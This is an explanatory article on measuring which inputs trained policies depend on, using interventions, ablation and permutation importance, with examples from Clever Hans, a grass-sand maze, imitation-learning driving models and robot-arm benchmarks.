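# How to test which inputs a trained policy depends on

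## What it means for a policy to depend on an input, and how the effect is measured

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to turn observations into actions. A game agent's policy maps screen images to button presses, a robot's maps camera frames and joint angles to motor commands, and a language-model agent's maps text to replies and tool calls. All of these systems receive far more information than they act on. To find out which parts of the input affect behaviour, experimenters change one part, hold the rest fixed, and compare what the policy does. The usual aim is to learn whether a system that performs well does so for the reasons its designers intended. A policy that succeeds by relying on an accidental regularity in its training environment is likely to fail when that regularity breaks.

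### Clever Hans

The standard example of the problem is Hans, a horse that answered questions by tapping its foot. Von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed Hans to visitors in Berlin in 1904. Hans added fractions, listed the factors of 28 and read numerals off cards. A commission of experts looked for deliberate signals from the people around the horse and found none. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the trials that established how the horse got its answers.

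Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. When the questioner could see the numeral on the card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present could see it, he was correct in 8% of 49 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When both men knew the sum, he got 29 of 31 right.

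These trials showed that Hans's answers depended on something in the questioner, but not how it reached him. Von Osten thought Hans could hear his inner speech. Pfungst instead tested sight, using blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. An earlier round with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. In the clear trials of that round, he was right 82% of the time when he could see the questioner and 24% when he could not. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which raises the 24% to about 53% and halves the apparent effect of sight.

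The last step was to find the signal and produce it on purpose. After asking a question, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number. Hans started tapping when they leaned and stopped when they jerked their heads. When Pfungst asked him to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six trials of this kind came out the same way. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without asking a question.

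Ordinary exhibitions could not have shown whether the horse was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner's head. The questioner knew the answer, so the problem and the head movement came together, and the horse would have tapped the same number either way.

### Policies, cues and interventions

The same reasoning applies to trained systems. Let $s$ be the situation as the policy observes it, consisting of separate features, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that situation. A cue is any feature of the input or the environment that could guide the policy, such as a floor colour, an object's position or a sentence in a prompt.

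A policy depends on a cue if its behaviour changes when an experimenter changes that cue alone. Such a change is called an intervention. The notation $do(C = c)$ means that the experimenter fixes cue $C$ at the value $c$, whatever its usual causes would have made it. In a causal model, every variable has an equation that determines it from its causes, and $do(C = c)$ replaces the equation for $C$ with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. When Pfungst stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, he replaced the usual cause of the head-jerk, his knowledge of the answer, with a number he chose.

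### Four claims about a cue

People who say that a system "uses" some piece of information may mean any of four things:

- the cue is available, meaning that it reaches the policy's input;
- the cue would help, meaning that a policy with access to it could do better than one without;
- the network encodes the cue, meaning that someone can read its value off the network's internal activity;
- behaviour depends on the cue.

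*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines three of these exactly. It draws a decision problem as a graph, where a cue $X$ is available if an arrow runs from $X$ to the decision $D$, meaning that the decision-maker can observe $X$. The cue is "material" (it would help) if removing that arrow lowers the best expected utility that any policy could reach. A particular policy "responds to" $X$ if some intervention $do(X = x)$ changes the decision under some setting of the background chance events.

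In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender has no bearing on grades in this example, so using it would not improve the predictions. Race is not an input, but it influences which school a student attends, and the school affects grades. The best predictor's output therefore varies with race even though it never observes race. Whether a policy counts as depending on a variable can thus depend on where the experimenter intervenes. Changing an applicant's race in the world, with all its consequences for schooling, is a different experiment from changing an entry on the form.

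A cue that would help may still go unused. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made artificial classification data with two features. One pointed to the right label 90% of the time. The other was never more reliable than that, but they made it easier to extract, for instance by scaling up its magnitude. They then tested the trained networks on a grid of inputs where the two features varied independently. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers leaned on the easy feature more than an ideal classifier would, and when the gap in ease was large enough they preferred it even though it was the worse guide. An image classifier did the same with two coloured shapes, favouring the larger shape over a smaller one whose colour predicted the label better. (Hermann and colleagues call ease of extraction "availability"; here an available cue is simply one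 that reaches the input.)

A probe is a small classifier fitted to a network's internal activity. It may recover a cue that has no effect on the network's actions, so finding that a network encodes a cue does not prove that the policy depends on it.

Only an intervention can establish that a policy depends on a cue, so none of the first three claims is enough. Even then, a policy meets the formal definition of "responds to" if it changes its action in just one situation out of a million, so we also have to measure how much it depends on the cue.

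### The grass-sand maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) reproduces the Clever Hans problem in a small game. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand. A reward pill lies at the end of the left or right arm, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches either end. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type always predicted the pill's side, while Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor type and pill side.

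For the test, the experimenters picked one of the two matched mazes at random, randomly decided whether to move the pill to the other arm, and let the agent run to the end. They intervened on the floor at random in the same way. The probabilities below come from 1000 rollouts (complete runs).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left, when the pill happens to be left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right, when the pill happens to be right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
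| Goes left, under *do*(pill left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right, under *do*(pill right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left, under *do*(floor grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right, under *do*(floor sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Watched in the matched mazes, the two agents are almost indistinguishable. Under intervention they come apart completely: agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. (Déletang and colleagues describe A's training mazes as sand with left and grass with right, yet their results have A going left on grass, so a label is presumably swapped somewhere. What follows pairs grass with left.)

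The gap between 0.996 and 0.536 for agent A comes from one difference between two formulas. Write $T$ for the arm the agent ends in and $R$ for the side of the pill. Let $q_{\text{grass}}$ be the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass, and $q_{\text{sand}}$ the same probability on sand. The observed probability of going left when the pill is on the left is

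$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid R{=}\text{left}) = q_{\text{grass}}\, P(\text{grass} \mid R{=}\text{left}) + q_{\text{sand}}\, P(\text{sand} \mid R{=}\text{left}).$$

The adjustment formula gives the probability under intervention:

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid do(R{=}\text{left})) = q_{\text{grass}}\, P(\text{grass}) + q_{\text{sand}}\, P(\text{sand}).$$

The formulas differ only in how they weight the floors. Conditioning selects the runs in which the pill was on the left. In the matched mazes, all of those runs had a grass floor, so selecting for the pill's position also selects for the floor. Intervening moves the pill without changing how common each kind of floor is.

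Suppose an idealised agent A always goes left on grass and right on sand, and the two floors are equally common. Conditioning gives $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$, while intervening gives $1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. An idealised agent B goes to the pill on either floor and scores 1 both ways. The measured 0.536 is close to one half for the same reason as A's score under intervention. The difference from one half is probably not due to the agent, because when a policy almost always follows the floor, the formula returns roughly the share of grass floors in the sample, which would have been about 53%.

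Déletang and colleagues estimated their probabilities with a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary run to each possible outcome. A perfect record over 250 runs therefore gives 251/252, or 0.996, rather than 1.

The adjustment formula also shows why watching for longer would not have helped. It requires the probability that the agent goes left when the floor is sand and the pill is on the left, but the matched mazes never contain that combination, so someone has to create it. With observations alone, a flat prior would set the missing probability to one half, and the formula would return about 0.75 for both agents. That number comes partly from the prior and does not distinguish A from B.

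The formula adjusts only for the floor, so it is correct only if nothing else both correlates with the pill's side and influences the agent. If the wall colour had also matched the pill's side and influenced the agent, the analyst would have had to adjust for it too. Choosing the pill's side by coin toss removes the need to identify these factors, because the toss makes the pill's side independent of the floor, the walls and everything else.

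Agent A's training mazes also show the difference between an input that would help a policy and one the policy depends on. The input must include the pill's position, since agent B finds the pill on either floor. In the matched mazes, each cue is enough to solve the task, so removing either one would not hurt the best policy's performance, and neither is material in Everitt and colleagues' sense. An agent that solves those mazes must still follow some cue, but which one depends on the training run and can't be determined by analyzing the task.

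Moving the pill showed that agent A was following something else, but not what. To find out, the experimenters had to guess that it was the floor and test the guess with another intervention. Déletang and colleagues remark that the floor was easy to spot by eye in this maze, but that analysts cannot generally count on the relevant feature being so obvious.

### Naming the cue, the contrast and the outcome

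The effect of an input on an action is the difference between the action's probabilities under two interventions on that input. When an experimenter puts the pill on the left, agent A goes left with probability 0.536. With the pill on the right, the table gives a probability of going left of $1 - 0.473 = 0.527$. The effect of the pill on agent A is therefore $0.536 - 0.527 = 0.009$. For agent B it is $0.996 - 0.004 = 0.992$. Switching the floor from sand to grass raises the probability of going left by 0.983 for agent A and by 0.012 for agent B.

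"Agent A depends on the floor" is shorthand for a claim that names a cue (the floor type), two values of that cue to compare (grass and sand), and an outcome (the arm where the agent ends up). The claim is hard to test if any of these is missing, because the answer can change with the values compared or the outcome measured.

Hans again shows how this goes wrong. Schillings, one of the horse's regular questioners, tried to disturb him with various movements, failed, and concluded that visual signals had no influence. Pfungst later found that upward head movements stopped the tapping, while moving the head sideways, forward or back had no effect, and neither did putting a hand into a pocket full of carrots. Schillings had varied the right general kind of cue, the questioner's movements, but had used the wrong contrast. The range of conditions also matters. The horse responded accurately to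 the head-jerk from up to three and a half metres away and never correctly from beyond four and a half, so a trial from across the courtyard would have shown no dependence on it.

### Three measures of an effect

An experimenter can measure an input's effect on the agent's next action, the goal it reaches, or the reward it collects.

The **action effect** is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with the cue at one value and at the other, over the same set of situations:

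$$\Delta_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac12 \sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s_i^{c}) - \pi(a \mid s_i^{c'})\right|.$$

Here $s_i^{c}$ is the $i$-th situation with the cue set to $c$ and everything else unchanged. The inner part, including the factor of one half, is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. For a policy that always takes its top-scoring action, the distance in each situation is 0 or 1, so the average is the share of situations in which changing the cue changes the action.

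When a controller outputs one exact number, such as a motor torque, even a tiny change in that number makes the distance 1, because the two outputs no longer overlap. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) deals with this by adding a little random noise to both actions before comparing them. For small changes, the distance then grows with the size of the change relative to the noise.

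The **goal effect** is the difference in how often the agent reaches a particular goal $g$:

$$\Delta_{\text{goal}} = P(\text{reaches } g \mid do(C{=}c)) - P(\text{reaches } g \mid do(C{=}c')).$$

The 0.983 for agent A and the floor is a goal effect, with the left arm as the goal.

The **return effect** is the difference in expected return, where the return $G$ adds up all future rewards $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and discounts later ones by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

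$$\Delta_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid do(C{=}c)] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid do(C{=}c')], \qquad G = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}.$$

These measures can disagree. Suppose an agent walks four steps to a fork, chooses the left or right corridor, and walks five more steps to a reward of 1, whichever corridor it chose. A lamp hangs over the fork. The agent goes left with probability 0.95 when the lamp is green and 0.05 when it is blue. At the fork, the distance between its action probabilities under the two colors is $\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9$, and the goal effect is also 0.9. The return effect is zero because the reward arrives on the tenth step either way, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ under both colors. Someone who looked only at returns would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the lamp, even though the lamp's color largely determines which corridor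 the agent takes.

Averaging can hide an action effect. In the example, the lamp matters for only one decision out of ten, so its action effect is 0.09 when averaged over the whole walk instead of 0.9. The figure means little unless the report says which situations it covers. An input with a small average action effect can also have a large effect on return. A warning light that changes one decision in a thousand, at the edge of a pit, has an average action effect of 0.001 but may determine the entire return.

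*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves a bound that connects the action and return measures. The return a policy loses when someone alters its observations is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance the alterations cause between its action distributions in any state. Return therefore cannot fall much if the action probabilities change little enough in every state. However, a small loss of return does not imply a small change in action probabilities, as the lamp shows. The constant is $2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$ times the largest possible reward. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, whereas two returns can never differ by more than 200 times it. At that discount rate, the bound is uninformative unless the distance stays below about 0.01 in every state.

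A milder mismatch appeared in a real agent. In another of Déletang and colleagues' games, a room contains a key and a reward behind a door that starts open or closed at random. Agent A trained with both kinds of door, and agent B only with closed ones. Closing the door raises agent A's chance of picking up the key from 0.513 to 0.998, while agent B nearly always picks it up whether the door is open or closed. Yet closing the door lowers A's rate of collecting the reward only from 0.995 to 0.960, and B's from 0.995 to 0.988. Measured by reward, neither agent seems to depend much on whether the door is open.

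Agent A's reward rate holds up largely because its behaviour depends on the door. It sees that the door is closed and fetches the key. When the experimenters prevented it from taking the key, its reward rate was 0.497. The effect on return can be measured in two ways. Changing the door itself shows how well the policy copes with closed doors. Making a closed door look open to the policy, without changing the door, would show how much its performance depends on seeing the door correctly. Agent A would presumably then miss the reward in many of the runs where it skipped the key.

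Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, measure this reliance by withholding features from the policy. They distinguish a feature's influence on behaviour, on outcomes and on predictions of future return, and argue that earlier studies often conflated these. A cue can change a prediction without changing any action. To measure a feature's contribution to return, they replace the policy with one that cannot see the feature and acts on the average of what the original would do across the values the feature might have had. They repeat this with every possible subset of the other features visible. The feature's contribution is its average gain in return, weighted so that every order of revealing the features counts equally. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory.

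An example from Beechey and colleagues shows why the Shapley value uses subsets. A parliament's 100 seats are divided 49, 49 and 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each party, including the smallest, gets a Shapley value of one third. But the vote still passes if any one party is removed from the full parliament, so withholding one party at a time would show no effect for any of them. Withholding one cue at a time can go wrong in the same way when another cue carries the same information. The drawback of the Shapley value is that the number of subsets doubles with every feature added. The two-value contrasts above take much less computation and are closer to the claims people usually want to check, such as whether grass instead of sand sends the agent left.

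### Open-loop and closed-loop measurement

An experimenter can measure an action effect from recordings by changing the cue in each logged observation and comparing the policy's action probabilities before and after, without carrying out any of the actions. This open-loop measurement requires little computation and no simulator, and the two inputs in each pair differ only in the cue. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts and its actions determine what it observes next. Measuring goal effects and return effects normally requires a closed-loop test, because they concern the result of a whole sequence of actions.

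A small open-loop effect can grow when the policy's actions determine what it sees next. Suppose disturbing a cue adds a 2% chance of a wrong turn at every step. On recorded frames the action effect is 0.02, which looks negligible. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one wrong turn is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If wrong turns are fatal, disturbing the cue ruins most episodes. If the agent can always turn back, it may not change the outcome. Recorded frames are not enough to distinguish these cases, because they contain only the situations the policy met when the cue was undisturbed.

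Once the two runs in a closed-loop comparison diverge, the agent is in different places and sees different things, so a difference in its tenth action reflects both the cue and everything the first nine actions changed. Chance events add noise. Déletang and colleagues remove much of that noise by drawing all randomness, in the world and in the agent, from a single fixed seed, which makes a rollout deterministic. The experimenter can then rewind the rollout to any step, change one thing, and run a second branch from there. Any difference between the branches results from that change.

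Testers also choose how long the intervention lasts. *BXRL* (2026) describes two versions of the Shapley method. The local version withholds the feature at a single state and measures expected return from there, and the global version withholds it at every state. The local test distinguishes a cue that the policy uses once, at a fork, from one that it uses at every step, while the global test may give similar results for both.

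Hans and his questioner also formed a closed loop. The questioner leaned forward, Hans began tapping, the questioner followed the taps, and his reaction to the right number made Hans stop. Pfungst broke the loop by deciding beforehand when to move and ignoring what the horse did, so his result concerns only the head-jerk. Sometimes, though, the experimenter wants to study the loop itself. In a memory test from the same report as the grass-sand maze, an agent with no internal memory appeared to "remember" an early signal by walking along one wall. The experimenter can observe this habit only by letting the agent walk.

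## Removing or scrambling an input

The most direct way to test whether a policy depends on an input is to take the input away, or scramble it, and see what changes. Ablation means removing the input or replacing it with an uninformative value. Randomisation means replacing it with a value from elsewhere in the data, so that it no longer carries information about the current situation. Both tests follow the same steps:

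1. Choose the input, including every channel through which the same information arrives. A driving planner may receive the car's speed as a number and also as a list of recent positions. Someone who deletes only the number leaves the speed recoverable.
2. Choose what goes in its place.
3. Run the policy with the replacement, on recorded observations or in a closed loop.
4. Compare the result with the intact condition, using the same situations, starting positions and random seeds.

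### Choosing the replacement

Most networks need a number in every input slot, so an experimenter who removes an input has to replace it with another value. The choice of value affects the result.

| Replacement | What it destroys | What it leaves behind | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The input's value | Nothing, if zero really is neutral | Zero may be a meaningful value |
| Mean value | All variation | The typical level | The mean may never occur in real data |
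| Random noise | The input's value | At most its overall range | The input looks unlike anything in training |
| Blur | Fine detail | Large shapes, colours and layout | The policy may need only what remains |
| Shuffling single values across episodes | The link to the current situation | How often each value occurs | Successive values jump about, and combinations may be impossible |
| A real sequence from another episode | The link to the current situation | Realistic values in a realistic order | The sequence may contradict the other inputs |

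Setting an input to zero causes problems when zero is a meaningful value. A planner that receives a speed of zero gets false information that the car is stationary, rather than no information about its speed. Using the mean causes a similar problem for a cue with two values. If a lamp is either green or blue, the mean is a colour halfway between them, which the policy has never seen.

False information can also lower a policy's performance more than missing information. Suppose a policy always walks to the arm of a two-armed maze where it sees a pill. If the experimenter displays the pill in a randomly chosen arm, the policy still finds the real pill half the time, but if the display always shows the wrong arm, the policy never finds it. Both results show that the policy depends on the displayed position, but only the first estimates how well it does without that information.

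Each replacement has its own side effects, so an effect that appears with the mean, with noise and with real values from other episodes is more convincing than one that appears only with zeros.

### Permutation importance

The standard score for shuffling is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (predictors that average many decision trees). Let $f$ be the trained model, $x_i$ its inputs in situation $i$, $y_i$ the correct output, and $L$ a loss that measures the error. Shuffle input $j$ across the $N$ situations, leave everything else in place, and call the result $x_i^{\pi,j}$. The importance of input $j$ is the increase in loss:

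$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i)) \right].$$

A single shuffle is partly luck. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead average over every way of giving one situation the input value of another. Write $x_{1}$ for the input under test and $x_{2}$ for all the others. The loss after switching is

$$\hat e_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \ne i} L\big(y_j, f(x_{1,i},\, x_{2,j})\big),$$

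and "model reliance" is the ratio $\hat e_{\text{switch}} / \hat e_{\text{orig}}$, where $\hat e_{\text{orig}}$ is the ordinary average loss. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the input costs nothing, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The difference between the two losses works as well, and is the only option when the original loss is zero.

Suppose there are ten recorded junctions, five with an arrow pointing left and five with one pointing right, and the arrow gives the correct turn at eight of the ten. A policy that always follows the arrow has a loss of 0.2. There are 90 ways of giving one junction another's arrow, and 48 of them produce a wrong turn, so the switched loss is $48/90 \approx 0.53$. The ratio of the switched loss to the original is 2.67, and the difference is 0.33. A second policy ignores the arrow and follows the road markings, which are also right at eight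 of the ten junctions. Its loss stays at 0.2 when the arrows are switched, so its ratio is 1 and its difference is 0.

The score measures lost accuracy, so it can miss an input that the policy depends on. If the arrow were right at only five junctions out of ten, the policy that follows it would have a loss of 0.5 both before and after switching. Its ratio would be 1, even though the arrow determines every turn the policy makes. The action effect doesn't have this problem because it doesn't take into account whether actions are correct.

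### Impossible combinations

Shuffling one input while holding the rest fixed can produce situations that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. The model saw no such records in training, so it extrapolates, and the importance score partly measures how it extrapolates.

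Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data where they knew how much each input mattered. The output was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had equal weights of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. They then gave the first two inputs a correlation of 0.9. With forests and neural networks, shuffling now ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. With linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

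A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The output depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$, so the data lay along a diagonal. Shuffling $x_2$ moved points off the diagonal into empty corners. A forest's prediction in an empty corner averages the outputs of training points some distance away, which differ in both inputs. The prediction therefore changed with $x_2$, which made $x_2$ look important. That forest does depend on $x_2$, but mostly in regions where the data never fall.

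One remedy is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given the other inputs, using the conditional distribution $P(x_j \mid x_{-j})$, where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the inputs except $j$. The formula for importance otherwise stays the same. The conditional distribution is rarely known, so Fisher and colleagues approximate it by predicting the input from the others, shuffling only the prediction errors, and adding them back. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that some of the resulting points still fall outside the range of the data. They first convert each input's ranks to a normal distribution, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale, and convert back. The new points then follow the original distribution exactly if the inputs are jointly normal after the conversion, which is unrealistic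 to expect of the pixels in a camera image.

Conditional replacement also measures something narrower, namely how much the model relies on what this input adds to the others. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ of the other's variance, so in a linear model the conditional score is about a fifth of the ordinary one.

When two inputs determine each other, conditional replacement gives both a score of zero. In the matched grass-sand mazes, the floor type fixes the pill's side, so conditional replacement always puts the pill back where it was, and both cues would score zero for both agents. Free shuffling creates the mismatched mazes that distinguished the two agents, and unlike pregnant men, those mazes are possible. Free shuffling is therefore better when the new combinations could occur and the aim is to learn which of two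 correlated cues a policy follows. When the combinations could not occur, the experimenter can shuffle the correlated inputs together as a block to test whether the policy depends on at least one of them.

### Ablation and retraining

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to train a new model without the input and compare its performance with the original's. Unlike ablation, which tests whether a trained policy uses the input, retraining tests whether the task needs it. Fisher and colleagues call this measure "algorithm reliance" and point out that, because it compares two models, it does not measure how much either relies on the input.

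Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how far apart the two answers can be. (This is Sara Hooker; Giles Hooker wrote the paper on permutation.) They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour and tested a standard image classifier:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 76.68% |
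| Intact | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

The third row shows that a tenth of the pixels is enough for most of the original accuracy, so the missing pixels did not hold nearly all the useful information. Much of the collapse in the second row must come from giving the classifier a kind of image it had not been trained on. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way.

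Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain, uses this result to grade methods that rank pixels by importance. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network, and grades the method higher the more accuracy falls.

A toy version of the benchmark shows why deleting inputs with retraining and deleting them without retraining can't replace each other. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which were related to the label, and deleted the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the deletions reached the 4 informative inputs. They attribute the quick fall to an error in the test without retraining. But all 16 inputs also shared some noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the 4. The original model therefore probably did depend on the 12 inputs,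 even though a retrained model could be accurate without them.

Retraining can miss a dependence on redundant inputs, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. Its scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing an importance map in ways that add no information about the model often raised its score, because blurry maps score better on the benchmark.

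A compromise is to mask inputs at random during training and give the network a second input listing which ones are masked. The network has then seen masked inputs in training, and a single network can act with any subset of the inputs. The drawback is that the experimenter is then testing a policy trained with masking, which may use its inputs differently from the policy someone wants to deploy.

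### Imitation learners that do worse with more information

That masking scheme comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which studies policies that learn by copying an expert's actions. The paper opens with an imagined example in which two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A receives images of the road and the dashboard, and model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model A can predict most of the driver's braking from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. Both models predict the recordings well, but on the road only B brakes for a pedestrian. When A is driving, the light stays off until A brakes, so it can't prompt A to start braking.

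De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect in real training runs. They added the expert's previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games, displaying it in the games as a small symbol on the screen. Comparison policies received random noise in its place, or the unaltered game image. Both kinds of policy predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When acting, however, the policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison policies did but played worse.

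Driving results from Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, show the same pattern. Two networks learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without. Lower perplexity means the network predicts the human driver better.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
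| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a widespread problem for imitators that see past observations. Experts tend to repeat what they just did, so an imitator that can work out the previous action can score well by repeating it.

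These retraining comparisons show that adding an input made the resulting policies worse, probably because they copied the last action. To show that a particular policy depends on its brake light, an experimenter would have to switch the light on or off for that policy and see whether its braking changes.

### Driving planners and the car's own motion

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on driving planners that take camera images and the car's "ego status" (its speed, acceleration and rate of turn) and predict its path over the next three seconds. The usual benchmark, nuScenes, compares that path with the one a human driver took.

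They first trained a small network on only the ego status and a driving command, without cameras. Its average error was 0.35 metres. Two leading planners, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres with cameras and ego status, and 1.25 and 1.03 metres without ego status. A planner can evidently score well on this benchmark without seeing the road. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human driver did.

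That result concerns the benchmark and leaves open whether VAD itself uses its cameras. To find out, Li and colleagues altered the inputs of the trained planner:

| Input to VAD | Average error (m) | Paths hitting other objects | Paths hitting a curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |

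With blank images, VAD's average error barely changed, and Li and colleagues describe its planning as largely unaffected. But curb collisions rose by half, so VAD does use its cameras for something, probably for staying on the road in bends. With a speed of zero, VAD predicted an almost stationary path, which is reasonable for a car at rest and also explains why it hit so few curbs. Any competent planner should respond strongly to its speed, so the worrying finding is VAD's weak response to blank images.

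Later work found similar reliance in planners built on vision-language models, which process both images and text. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, retrained such planners with different inputs missing. A planner given only a text description of the car's motion and route, without images or written reasoning, matched or beat the full version. When the motion and route information was removed, performance dropped sharply.

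Other results suggest that the reliance on ego status comes from how people build and train planners. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports a planner with a lower error when given images alone (0.71) than when given ego status alone (0.90), the reverse of the pattern in two earlier vision-language planners. In *DriveMLP* (2026), adding ego status lowered the driving score of a network trained by imitation from 61.25 to 54.76, but raised the score of one trained by reinforcement learning from 78.79 to 90.38. This fits de Haan and colleagues' account, because a policy trained in a closed loop experiences the consequences of its own actions and can learn that copying them fails.

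*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far, on Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. On 120 recorded clips, the researchers blanked the cameras, removed the record of the car's motion, or swapped in different written reasoning, and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the motion record shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement.

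Some of the tenfold difference arises because the distance a car travels in the next few seconds depends mostly on its current speed, so a planner without that speed cannot predict the distance accurately. Cercola and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model responds to a hazard. In 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake to avoid a stopped vehicle ahead, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with runs in which that vehicle kept moving. The model's speed does depend on the obstacle, but too weakly to prevent a crash in 13 of the 24 scenes.

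### One ablation, four sets of robot tasks

The effect of removing an input also depends on the tasks. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed four inputs in turn from a policy that controls a simulated robot arm. They tested it on the four task suites of the LIBERO benchmark, with 500 episodes per suite. The body state is the robot's own record of its position. The figures are percentage success rates.

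| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
| Wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| Prompt | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| Body state | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |

Removing the prompt lowers the score by 2.4 points on the Object suite and 88 on Goal. Every Goal task starts from the same scene, so only the prompt distinguishes them. The resulting 8.8% is about what a policy would get by picking one of the suite's ten tasks at random. In the Object suite, the scene presumably reveals the task. Removing the image also has little effect on Object, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fixed layout. Only the target object changes, so the arm can reach for the usual place. The wrist camera may also help, since it has its own row in the results table and presumably stays on when the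 main image is removed. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps, so errors have more chances to accumulate.

Chen and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the policy for each row, but they probably did, because their policy without body state reproduces recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full policy. That would be surprising if the policy had lost an input it was trained to expect. If they did retrain it, the 97.2% result shows that a policy can solve the Object tasks without a prompt, but not whether the full policy ignores its prompt. Other researchers have tested for this in trained robot policies by blanking their instructions.

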